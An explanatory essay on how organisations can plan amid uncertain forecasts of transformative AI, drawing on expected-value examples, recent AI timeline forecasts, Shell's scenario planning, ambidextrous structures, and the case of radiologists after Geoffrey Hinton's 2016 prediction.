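# The singularity planning paradox: preparing for transformative AI while running an organisation today

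## What it means to plan for transformative AI and run an organisation today

The singularity planning paradox is the difficulty an organisation faces when its leaders think artificial intelligence (AI) may soon change society beyond recognition, but must still hire staff, sign contracts and meet a budget this year. The phrase is not an established term, and no literature on planning or AI seems to use it. Researchers call AI that causes such a change transformative AI. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), uses that term for AI that alters a whole civilisation, for instance by doubling the global rate of technological progress or leaving half of all people permanently unemployable. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a related but looser term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work, and forecasters define it differently.

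The head of research at a drug company must decide this year whether to develop a new medicine. The decision has a ten-year lead time, which is the delay between committing to an action and getting its benefit. Development will cost £100 million a year for ten years, and the medicine will then earn £250 million a year for another ten, until its patent runs out. These figures are invented, and they leave out interest and the ordinary risk that the medicine does not work. The example also assumes, for now, that transformative AI brings better treatments on the day it arrives and makes this one worthless.

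If that day comes in two years, the company will have spent £200 million and will stop the programme. She should have kept the money or put it into something that pays within two years. If it comes in ten years, the result is worse, because the company will have spent the full £1,000 million and sold nothing. It would have done better to buy a medicine three years from sale and collect seven years of income from it. If it comes in thirty years, the patent will have expired a decade earlier and the programme will have made a surplus of £1,500 million, so she would have been wrong to hesitate.

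She does not know which date is right, so she has to weigh them. If she gives a 25% chance to two years, 25% to ten and 50% to thirty, the programme is worth (0.25 × −200) + (0.25 × −1,000) + (0.5 × 1,500), or £450 million on average. If only her beliefs about AI change, and the chances become 40%, 40% and 20%, the programme loses £180 million on average.

### Whether it is a paradox

The assumption that AI makes the medicine worthless could also be wrong, because AI might halve the length of clinical trials and so raise the value of a compound that doctors have already tested in people. The word "singularity" stands for this deeper ignorance. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the term, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that once machines exceed human intelligence they will drive progress themselves, including by designing still more intelligent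 machines on ever shorter timescales. He called the result a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Science-fiction writers, he thought, had felt the effect first because their careful extrapolations now ran into an opaque wall, and a ten-year business plan is also an extrapolation.

Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also considered the possibility that it would not happen. His bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists a 2007 talk for the Long Now Foundation, "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

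Strictly, a paradox is a set of statements that each look true but cannot all be true. The candidates here are that a responsible organisation plans for the futures it thinks likely, that its leaders think a singularity is likely within ten years, and that nobody can plan past a singularity. These conflict only if planning means predicting what will happen, and a planner can instead compare projects by expected value. Let *p* be the chance that transformation comes before a project pays off, *V* the project's value if it does not, and *W* its value if it does. The expected value is (1 − *p*)*V* + *pW*. If *W* is the same for every project, say because money no longer matters, then two projects with equal lead times keep their ranking whatever *p* is, and a project with a longer lead time loses more of its value. So a company whose chief executive expects AGI in three years can sign a twenty-year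 lease without contradicting itself, provided the lease is good enough if she is wrong.

That makes the problem mostly an ordinary trade-off under unusual uncertainty. The hard part is that nobody has evidence about *W*, not even about its sign. Cash the company saves might be worth a great deal after the transformation, or nothing. Estimates of *p* are also uncertain, because they come from forecasters who disagree by decades.

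### Timelines and what they measure

A timeline is a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. People tend to quote one year, but a careful forecaster assigns probabilities to many. Ord's median is 2038, and he thinks there is an 80% chance that advanced AI will arrive in between 3 and 100 years. Such forecasts are lopsided because advanced AI cannot arrive in the past but may arrive very late. The most likely single year is therefore well before the median, and giving only one of these years leaves out most of the forecast.

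The most alarming recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of runaway AI progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update responds to an estimate from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and estimated that progress there was running at about twice its historical pace, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive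 model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

Their calculations still give different dates. A version of their model fitted to METR's estimate puts the median in February 2027, while an extrapolation from staff reports of AI's help with their work gives mid-2028. They published in haste and say there may be errors. Outsiders also cannot check much of the basis, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

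The same forecasters have also moved their estimates both later and earlier. Eli Lifland's median for AI that outperforms top experts moved from 2033 in July 2025 to 2035 that November (*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*). By April 2026, his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for fully automated software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported that little had changed (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). A manager who rewrote a ten-year plan at every revision would have pushed it back in 2025 and pulled it forward in 2026.

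Other forecasters ask about different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) draws on a standing panel whose members estimate when most of them will agree that AGI exists. Lee's Korean commentary *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) gives the panel's definition as AI that beats experts in the top 10% at 90% of non-physical tasks for at most five times the human cost. Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, runs one question on "weakly general AI" and a stricter one that includes a robotics test. The research group AI Impacts polls authors at the main AI conferences, and Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises the latest round.

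| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, list of AGI questions, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, list of AGI questions, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
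| Ord, for Forethought, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio, polled December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio, polled December 2024 | Every occupation becomes automatable | 50% chance by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

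The two AI Impacts rows come from the same survey, but their dates differ by 56 years because the question was worded differently. The survey's organisers cannot fully explain the gap. Only about 10% of the people they invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies, who now publish less, are probably under-represented. The institute's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, so a median without that condition would be later.

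Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Recent evidence is also mixed. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle only much shorter tasks there than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap grew between June and October. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred, especially superforecasters (people with an exceptional record at prediction).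 Heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months took six to eighteen.

Naam's kind of evidence is more relevant to an organisation that wants to know what AI will do in its own offices next year. Todd's gives reason to suspect that the late dates in the table are too late, though eighteen months of misses aren't enough to tell by how much. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a careers charity's review of five groups of forecasters, found that every group had shortened its estimates and that none looked especially reliable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who puts a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that or has no fallback in case things take longer.

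### Words for the choices

Planners have several kinds of action available under such a spread, and the drug company can illustrate all of them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | The time between committing to an action and getting its benefit | The new medicine earns nothing for ten years. |
| Bet | A commitment that pays only if one particular timeline proves right | The company closes its laboratories because it expects AI to discover every drug by 2028. |
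| Hedge | An action that costs something in the likeliest future in order to limit the loss in another | The company expects late arrival but pays extra for trial contracts that it can cancel. |
| Robust action | An action worth its cost on every plausible timeline | The company puts its old trial records in order, which helps its staff this year and any AI system later. |
| Option value | What it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known | The company starts the programme but keeps the right to stop after two years. |
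| Trigger | An observable event that planners choose in advance as the signal to change the plan | The board will review the programme when AI completes multiweek software projects unaided, a signal that Sarma and colleagues propose. |

If the company in the earlier calculation had signed ten-year contracts it could not cancel, the arrival of transformative AI in year two would cost it £1,000 million instead of £200 million. On the 25/25/50 beliefs, the programme's average value would fall from £450 million to £250 million. The right to cancel therefore has an option value of £200 million, and the company should pay up to that much for it.

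Triggers are harder to value because they can misfire. Suppose a trigger fired in year five, correctly signalling that transformation would come in year ten. The company would save five years of spending, or £500 million. This case has a 25% chance, so the expected saving is £125 million. If the trigger fired in the thirty-year world, the company would abandon a medicine that still had £2,000 million of net income ahead of it. On these numbers, the trigger is worth having only if it misfires less than one time in eight in that world.

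### Why budgets favour the present

Organisations struggled to fund distant, uncertain work long before AI. James March, an organisation theorist at Stanford, gave the standard account in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). Exploration means trying experiments, new markets and ideas that may come to nothing, while exploitation means refining what the organisation already does well. Both compete for the same money and attention. Exploitation brings returns sooner and more reliably, and its results are easier to trace to the people responsible, so annual comparisons tend to favour it. Practice then makes the organisation better at its existing work, which strengthens exploitation's advantage in the next comparison. March thought this process was effective in the short run and self-destructive in the long run, but he also warned that an organisation that only explores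 collects half-developed ideas and never becomes good at anything.

March supported the argument with a computer model in which an organisation's members gradually adopted its shared beliefs, while those beliefs shifted towards the views of members who had been right more often. Organisations ended up with more accurate beliefs when their members conformed slowly, because unusual views survived long enough for others to learn from them. An analyst who spends a year on what AI might do to the drug business in 2035 is exploring in March's sense, and her salary is a cost in this year's accounts with no income to offset it.

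In 2024, Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, wrote in his newsletter One Useful Thing that he had talked to many people in industry, government and universities whose planning horizons often reached a decade or more. He found that very few of their organisations were seriously allowing for continued improvement in AI, although they planned for recessions, elections and natural disasters.

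Mollick attributed the lack of planning to the way people talk about AI as much as to the uncertainty. Public debate centres on superintelligence, and because nobody can plan for a "machine god", neither sceptics nor believers plan at all. Managers also underrate what AI can already do, because the companies that build it publish little guidance for ordinary users and hardly anyone in his audiences had spent the ten or so hours it takes to learn a current system. Whenever AI passed a supposed limit, people turned their attention to whatever it still did badly. He recommended planning for four futures at once, in which AI's abilities level off, grow steadily, grow exponentially or reach AGI. Even the first, he argued, would bring years of disruption, because organisations have barely absorbed the systems they already have.

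There is little evidence that this has changed since 2024. Ord wrote in 2026 that the world at large still hedges too little against early arrival, and Sarma and colleagues note that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts. Mollick generalised from conversations and Ord gave a judgement, but neither counted how many ten-year plans mention AI.

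## Shell's scenario planners and the separation of long-range work from daily business

Royal Dutch Shell made one of the best-known attempts to protect exploration, in March's sense, from the annual budget. In 1965 it introduced a computerised system that planned the whole business, from oil well to petrol station, six years ahead. Many of Shell's projects had longer lead times than that, and the system assumed that the next few years would resemble the last few. That same year Jimmy Davidson, who ran planning for the exploration and production division, gave a company veteran named Ted Newland a cubicle in London and told him to think about the future. Davidson later brought in Pierre Wack, a former magazine editor who had run planning for Shell's French company. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), who had both worked at Shell, tell this story in *Living in the Futures*, using interviews with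 almost every surviving member of the operation.

### How the planners built scenarios

Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, described the method as a series of corrections to early mistakes. His first scenarios, for Shell's French company, were built on two questions, how much natural gas would reach the market and whether France would open its oil trade, with two possible answers to each. Managers already knew that both questions were open, so the four scenarios gave them only obvious and conflicting advice. Shell's planners did much the same in 1971 with four scenarios for the whole group. The directors were used to risk, since they regularly decided whether to spend $5 million or $50 million on looking for oil. But geologists could tell them how one site compared with another, and they had no similar way to judge the scenarios.

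Wack's remedy was to separate uncertainties from what he called predetermined elements, events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to unfold. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone can forecast high water at Rishikesh in two days and further downstream a few days later. To find the equivalent in the oil trade, the planners studied each producing country's interests. They expected Iran's reserves to grow for about five years and then shrink, after which its government would do better to raise prices than output. Saudi Arabia could pump far more oil, but it would then earn more than it could usefully spend. They concluded that no country had both ample reserves and enough use for the money to want to pump at full speed. Meanwhile, demand for imported oil was about to grow much faster. A sellers' market was therefore coming, but the planners did not know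 when it would arrive or how governments would react.

In September 1972 the planners showed the directors two families of scenarios. The first assumed a supply disruption in 1975, when a price agreement with the producing countries was due for renegotiation, and varied the response. The second showed what would have to happen for the world to escape a disruption, and most of it was meant to look implausible. One version required ten years of low economic growth. Another required three "miracles" at once: explorers would find huge reserves everywhere, producing countries would pump as much as their customers wanted, and no war or accident would ever require spare capacity. Shell's explorers estimated a 30% chance of finding enough oil in any one region, and only a very small chance of finding enough in all of them.

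The directors then extended scenario planning to the central offices and the larger national companies, and decided to warn governments informally. The planners also asked the main refining and marketing companies to test their current strategies against two of the disruption scenarios. Within months, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. He concluded that he had misunderstood his job, because managers act on a mental model of the world and a well-researched document is useless if it doesn't change that model.

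In the 1973 scenarios the planners treated the disruption as certain. They told exploration managers to expect to lose most of their concessions in the producing countries. Refiners and marketers could no longer count on growth to absorb excess capacity, because oil demand would now grow more slowly than the economy. Each national company would need its own plan, since the shock would affect each country differently. The planners didn't know when the shock would come, so they simulated it before, during and after an economic downturn.

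Shell's planners also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late. Shell needed roughly five years to bring a new facility into service and fifteen to pay one off. Managers could use the scenarios to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared for a disruption that had not yet come.

### What Shell gained

War in the Middle East and an oil embargo followed in October 1973, and Wack wrote that these events convinced the managers who still doubted him. Shell phased out the old planning system and gave its national companies more independence. Wack believed this helped Shell adjust faster, but he offered no figures.

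The planners foresaw a disruption, but not its date or size. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, reports that the highest oil price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist a year later, says he had privately told its chairman to expect $10 to $12, and that the actual rise was in line with this. His own account is the only evidence for the private forecast.

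The financial benefit is harder to establish. Shell (2013) wrote that the early scenarios had included choices the company could make to soften the effects of an oil crisis. In Jefferson's experience, the scenario team mainly talked managers out of ill-founded expansion. In 1975 he persuaded the chemicals planners that their customers were only restocking and that the market had not recovered. In 1981 he used a scenario called "Hard Times" to argue successfully against expanding refineries. Without a comparison with other oil companies, it is hard to know how much of this Shell would have done anyway.

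Scenarios also helped lead Shell into a bad investment. In one of the 1971 scenarios, coal and nuclear power took a much larger share of the energy market, and Davidson later recalled that the planners' work led directly to Shell's investments in both. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a new type of reactor. Shell later concluded that the reactor could not be profitable at realistic prices, and Gulf bought back the stake in 1981. Some people had warned as early as 1971 that nuclear plants had long lead times, and Shell's planners accepted the point in 1978. Jefferson adds that Wack and Newland overlooked the risk of a second oil shock, which came after the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979. Jefferson had suspected since 1976 that the Shah would fall, but only one colleague on the team agreed. He had often disagreed with Wack, so his account deserves as much caution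 as Wack's.

Wilkinson and Kupers looked for cases in which Shell had anticipated events better than other companies and found "no solid examples". But they think that scenarios about a particular project or country improved decisions, and that the global ones helped indirectly by making managers quicker to adapt. In the 1980s the directors largely ignored the scenarios, and Shell came close to shutting the scenario operation at least three times in more than 45 years.

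### Whether scenarios change managers' judgement

Shell's record matters to other organisations too. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, a US government report from around 2003 estimated that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed used Shell's process or one derived from it. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, complain that most writers on scenario planning explain how to do it and assert that it works, but rarely show this with a robust method. Paul Schoemaker, one of the field's most cited researchers, has called the evidence "anecdotal".

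Before 2014, only a few experiments had tested the effects of scenarios on judgment, all with students. In one, business students gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. In another, psychology students became more confident than a control group that had seen no scenarios. In a third, scenarios reduced framing bias (the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently), and students rated their own decisions more highly. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reviews this work and reports three experiments with people who knew the subject.

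The participants, who included company owners, transport executives and government planners, considered which roads, railways and ports an American region should invest in over thirty years. Each person gave an opinion before the workshop and again at the end. In the morning, small groups each worked on one scenario and judged the investments as if that future were certain. In the afternoon, everyone compared the results from all the scenarios. The host agencies wanted usable advice from every expert, so the researchers had no control group.

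At a state transport department, experts changed their recommendation or their confidence in it in 55% of 343 judgements. At a port, the figure was 69% of 285. Average confidence at the port barely moved, from 81.1% to 81.4%, because the shifts in each direction cancelled out. The experts were updating according to the scenario they had studied. When their group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of their changes favoured it, compared with 47% of changes across all investments. Experts who were certain at the start were about half as likely to change their minds as the whole group.

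The third experiment, at a federal agency, is the most relevant to an organisation that doesn't know when the change it fears will come. Twenty-seven experts chose how to fund thirteen kinds of infrastructure, with options ranging from committing to specific projects now to setting money aside and deciding later. The share of answers favouring immediate commitment, the least flexible option, fell from 65% to 50%, while the share favouring the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. Immediate commitment may have remained so common because American infrastructure was in poor repair and needed the money in any future.

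These results are better evidence than anecdotes, but without a control group, the effect of scenarios can't be separated from the effect of spending a day discussing infrastructure with other experts. The statistical test in the third experiment also treats its 351 answers as independent, although each person gave thirteen of them, so the finding is less secure than it looks. None of the three experiments shows whether the new judgements were better than the old ones.

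Organisations can also treat scenario planning as a formality. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies. Most of the companies gave little detail about how they had built the scenarios or how the results had affected their strategy.

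### A separate unit for new work

In 1972, Wack's team could think about 1985 because it did not have to run a refinery, but two-thirds of the people running the business carried on as before. One solution, usually called organisational ambidexterity, is to put new work in a separate unit with its own staff, processes and culture, and to connect that unit to the main business through the senior managers.

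In *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004), the business professors O'Reilly and Tushman reported on 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries. They counted an attempt as successful if the product sold or the company applied what it had learned.

| Structure | Attempts | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ambidextrous: a separate unit, joined to the main business through senior managers | 15 | More than 90% |
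| Functional: the work stays inside existing departments | 7 | 25% |
| Cross-functional team: staff from several departments, outside the usual chain of command | 9 | None |
| Unsupported team: an independent unit with no link to senior management | 4 | None |

The existing business almost always held steady or improved under the ambidextrous structure and often declined under the others. Eight projects switched to the ambidextrous structure from another one, and seven of them then did substantially better. Three switched away from it, and two of those did substantially worse.

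*USA Today* illustrates the value of linking separate units at the top. In 1995 its publisher, Tom Curley, set up an online news service on a separate floor with staff from outside the paper. The service made a small profit but grew slowly, because the newspaper's executives saw it as a competitor and kept most of the money. Its head wanted to break away from the newspaper entirely. Curley replaced her in 2000 and kept the unit separate, but he had its new head meet the newspaper's editor every day. He also tied executives' bonuses to shared targets and dismissed 40% of his executive team.

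A success rate above 90% may depend on how the companies were selected. O'Reilly and Tushman looked for businesses that were trying to improve existing products and launch radical ones at the same time, but they do not explain how they found them. Suppose thirty companies had set up ambidextrous units and half had failed. If the failed units had closed and the researchers had heard of only one of them, they would have counted 15 successes in 16 attempts, or 94%. The sample contains many failures under the other structures, so this explanation works only if a closed unit is easier to miss than a failed team.

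A second problem is that the companies chose their own structures. A chief executive who cares about a project is more likely to give it a separate unit and a place at senior meetings, and the project may succeed because of her support rather than the structure. The projects that switched structures are better evidence, since each can be compared with its own past. But companies tend to reorganise projects that are doing badly, and some of those would have recovered anyway. Curley changed the managers and bonuses along with the structure, so no one can tell which of the three mattered. The percentages are also rough, because a quarter of seven projects is not a whole number. The study is a reason to try the structure, but it doesn't show how likely the structure is to succeed.

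The Shell case has the same flaw, and it is only one example. Management writers made it famous because an oil shock came soon after the planners had warned of one. A company whose planners warned just as carefully of something that never happened would not have become a model for others.

### When the organisation's own business may disappear

The phantom scenarios carry over best to AI. Suppose the board of the drug company in the earlier example expects transformative AI in two years and cancels the new medicine. If AI comes in year seven, five years later than expected, cancelling will have saved £700 million. If it comes in year seventeen, the medicine would have earned seven years of income, leaving a surplus of £750 million that the board has given up. Shell's planners wrote phantom scenarios for a disruption they thought certain, and the exercise is even more useful to people who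 think theirs only likely. Some predetermined elements also carry over, because the company knows when its patents and leases expire whatever happens to AI.

The analysis of interests carries over less well. Wack could predict what Iran would do because it would still be a country that needed revenue. Nobody can predict with similar confidence how governments or customers would behave after a transformation, or whether a drug company would still have a role.

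Shell's managers were also asked to imagine a poorer and slower oil business, which is easier than imagining no oil business at all. A better parallel is NASA's Johnson Space Center, which Chermack and colleagues describe from a study co-written by a NASA insider. In 2005 its new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a planning team wrote three scenarios that took account of commercial and foreign spaceflight. The centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, in which the centre kept its traditional role. The team's ideas later spread, and the centre formed alliances with industry and appointed a chief technologist. An organisation that expects transformative AI soon may not have time for its leaders to change their minds so slowly.

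The evidence for ambidexterity is weakest when a breakthrough is meant to replace the company's own product, which is also when ambidexterity would matter most. O'Reilly and Tushman mention this case as an exception to their result, because existing departments did as well as separate units. The structure also relies on the old business to pay for the new one. Ciba Vision, a contact-lens maker they present as a success, used the profits from its conventional lenses to develop disposable ones, and took ten years to raise its annual sales from about $300 million to more than $1 billion. A company that expects AI to end its main business in three years would lose that income before the new unit could replace it.

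## Staffing decisions based on forecasts of AI: radiology and corporate layoffs

A forecast about AI can affect an organisation's staff long before AI affects its products, because the organisation decides every year whom to train and hire. The best-known case concerns radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He compared them to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down, and said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do their work better within five years, or ten at most.

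The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling himself. He now distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading images from Hinton's recommendation to stop training radiologists. Hinton knew a great deal about image recognition, but the case for closing training programmes also depended on hospitals, insurers and the rest of a radiologist's job.

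The advice relied on Hinton's timeline being right, and its effects would take years to appear. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that an American radiology residency, the hospital training that follows medical school, often takes five or six years. A hospital that closed its programme in 2017 would have reduced the country's supply of new radiologists from 2022 onwards.

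### What happened to radiologists after 2016

Hospitals did not take the advice. They offered 1,176 residency places in diagnostic radiology in 2014, according to a copy of statistics from the NRMP, the national scheme that matches American medical graduates to residencies, posted by a forum user (UCLA2014, *New 2014 NRMP Charting Outcomes*, 2014). The scheme's own report, *Results and Data 2026 Main Residency Match* (2026), lists 1,129 places in 2022 and 1,239 in 2026. These later figures exclude interventional radiology, in which doctors use scans to guide procedures inside the body, and where places rose from 168 in 2022 to 238 in 2026.

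Based on figures from the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2026), 98% of diagnostic radiology places were filled in 2026. But fewer people applied than in 2025, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). An interventional radiologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that talk of AI replacing radiologists may be discouraging medical students. If so, the forecast could cause a shortage of radiologists even though no hospital acted on it.

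Radiologists are hard to find. A recruiting platform counted 7,469 open posts in May 2026, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. The number of active radiologists has grown about 10% in ten years, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

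This was despite rapid growth in the number of AI products for radiology. Only 25 were on the American market in 2016, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026). Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) reports that by December 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had authorised 1,039, or nearly 80% of all the medical AI on its list.

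### Why better image reading did not cut demand

Part of Hinton's prediction came true almost at once, when in 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, in Works in Progress, explains why results like this did not lead hospitals to employ fewer people.

Most radiology AI products do one task on one kind of image, such as checking chest scans for lung nodules. About 60% of them are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of scans. A radiologist who wanted to use AI for even a modest part of her day would have to switch between dozens of models. Many models are also less accurate outside the hospital that supplied their training data, sometimes by as much as 20 percentage points.

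Doctors also use AI differently in a clinic than in a trial. In the 1990s, radiologists found more breast cancers in controlled tests when software marked suspicious areas on the X-ray. But in a later study of 430,000 routine scans at 43 American clinics, the seven clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. In a 2004 trial, specialists who used such software caught barely half of the cancers, while those who read the same films without it caught 68%. Many of the specialists using the software seem to have assumed that a film was clean if the software hadn't marked it.

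Law and insurance also keep doctors involved. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers in the US, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Many malpractice insurers won't cover diagnoses made by software alone, because a single software fault could harm thousands of patients.

Even if AI read images perfectly, radiologists would still have much of their job to do. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and similar work. One reader of Mousa's article objected that the study's total included meals and hands-on procedures, so a typical radiologist probably spends more than 36% of her working time on images.

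Cheaper scans also increase demand for scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, one Canadian hospital raised its radiologists' output by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs. Results came back sooner, so doctors ordered more scans, and imaging per insured American patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

A rough calculation shows how these two facts affect the number of radiologists hospitals need. Suppose AI halves the time needed to read a scan, and a radiologist's other work grows in proportion to the number of scans. If reading takes 36% of her time, the work per scan falls by 18%. Radiologists' case loads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and 0.82 × 1.25 is 1.025, so hospitals would need 2.5% more radiologists. If reading takes 60% of her time, the work per scan falls by 30%, and hospitals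 would need about 12% fewer.

In May 2025, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). He now expects AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient", according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. This differs from predicting their replacement, because greater efficiency could reduce or increase the number of radiologists, depending on demand.

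He may yet be right about the direction. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", a claim that AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes. Some health-system leaders see regulation as the main obstacle. If they are right, a change in government rules could alter demand for radiologists much faster than hospitals can train doctors.

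### What a five-year halt would have removed

If hospitals had taken no new radiology residents from 2017 to 2021, they would have trained about 5,750 fewer radiologists, based on an estimated 1,150 diagnostic places a year from the 2014 and 2022 figures. Residents who started in those years would all have finished the five-year residency by the summer of 2026.

Assuming the US has about 40,000 radiologists, the loss would be 14% of the workforce. The profession would have shrunk by about 6% over the decade instead of growing by 10%. The missing doctors would equal roughly three-quarters of the posts now open. The true loss might be smaller, because some older radiologists would have put off retirement and hospitals could have recruited abroad. It might also be larger, because the estimate leaves out interventional radiology.

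Hospitals could not have repaired the damage quickly. Hinton's five-year date passed in 2021, but if training programmes had reopened in 2022, the first new radiologists would not have qualified until 2027.

Training too many radiologists would have done less harm than training too few. If AI had made radiologists unnecessary in 2021, hospitals would have trained several thousand specialists they didn't need, but patients would still have had their scans read, and many of those doctors could have moved to another specialty after a few more years of training. Someone who gave Hinton's forecast a 50% chance in 2016 should therefore still have rejected his advice to stop training radiologists. She could have hedged by moving some training places to interventional radiology, where doctors do physical work that AI can't. Hospitals have since expanded that specialty, though nobody has shown that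 AI was the reason.

### Companies that cut staff before AI could do the work

Other employers have acted on forecasts like Hinton's. In December 2025 *Harvard Business Review* surveyed more than 1,000 executives at companies around the world. Tom's Hardware's *Claimed 1,100 percent increase in AI-driven layoffs in 2025 might be misleading* reports that the vast majority of companies in the survey that had changed their staffing because of AI had acted on what they expected it to do later, not on gains they had already seen. More than 600 of the executives said their companies had already reduced staff in anticipation.

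Executives have reason to exaggerate AI's role in a layoff. Investors may prefer hearing that a company is adopting new technology to hearing that its sales are weak, and critics have accused some firms of using AI as an excuse. Employers attributed about 55,000 American layoffs to AI in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), a small number in a country with some 160 million workers.

Other surveys suggest much smaller effects. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta and its partners surveyed 603 finance executives in November and December 2025. The bank's *How Might AI Change the Workplace* (2026) found little evidence that AI had reduced employment at the executives' firms or would soon do so. The executives expected a shift from routine clerical jobs to skilled technical ones, particularly at larger companies. The results may conflict less than they seem to, since a company can dismiss some people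 because of AI and hire others. In Chief Executive's *C-Suite Survey Finds AI Already Cutting Jobs At One-Third Of Companies*, nearly a third of companies had cut jobs because of AI, yet 53% of companies in a separate poll by the magazine planned to increase their total staff in 2026.

It is unclear whether early staff cuts have improved financial returns. The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies that had at least $1 billion in revenue and were already using AI agents (systems that carry out multistep tasks on their own) or other automation. Zepeda (2026) reports in *'AI Won't Take Your Job' and Other Things CEOs Say* that 80% of the companies had reduced staff, but those that cut most had almost the same financial returns as those that cut least. The cuts may still have helped, because struggling companies are more likely to make deep cuts and might have done worse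 without them.

In a commentary for Fortune (2026), a researcher who helped study company accounts and millions of employee reviews suggests another explanation. Layoffs made in the name of AI worsen employees' attitudes to it, and those attitudes are among the best predictors of whether a firm that uses AI becomes more productive. On this account, a company that dismisses people to pay for AI makes the remaining staff less willing to use it well.

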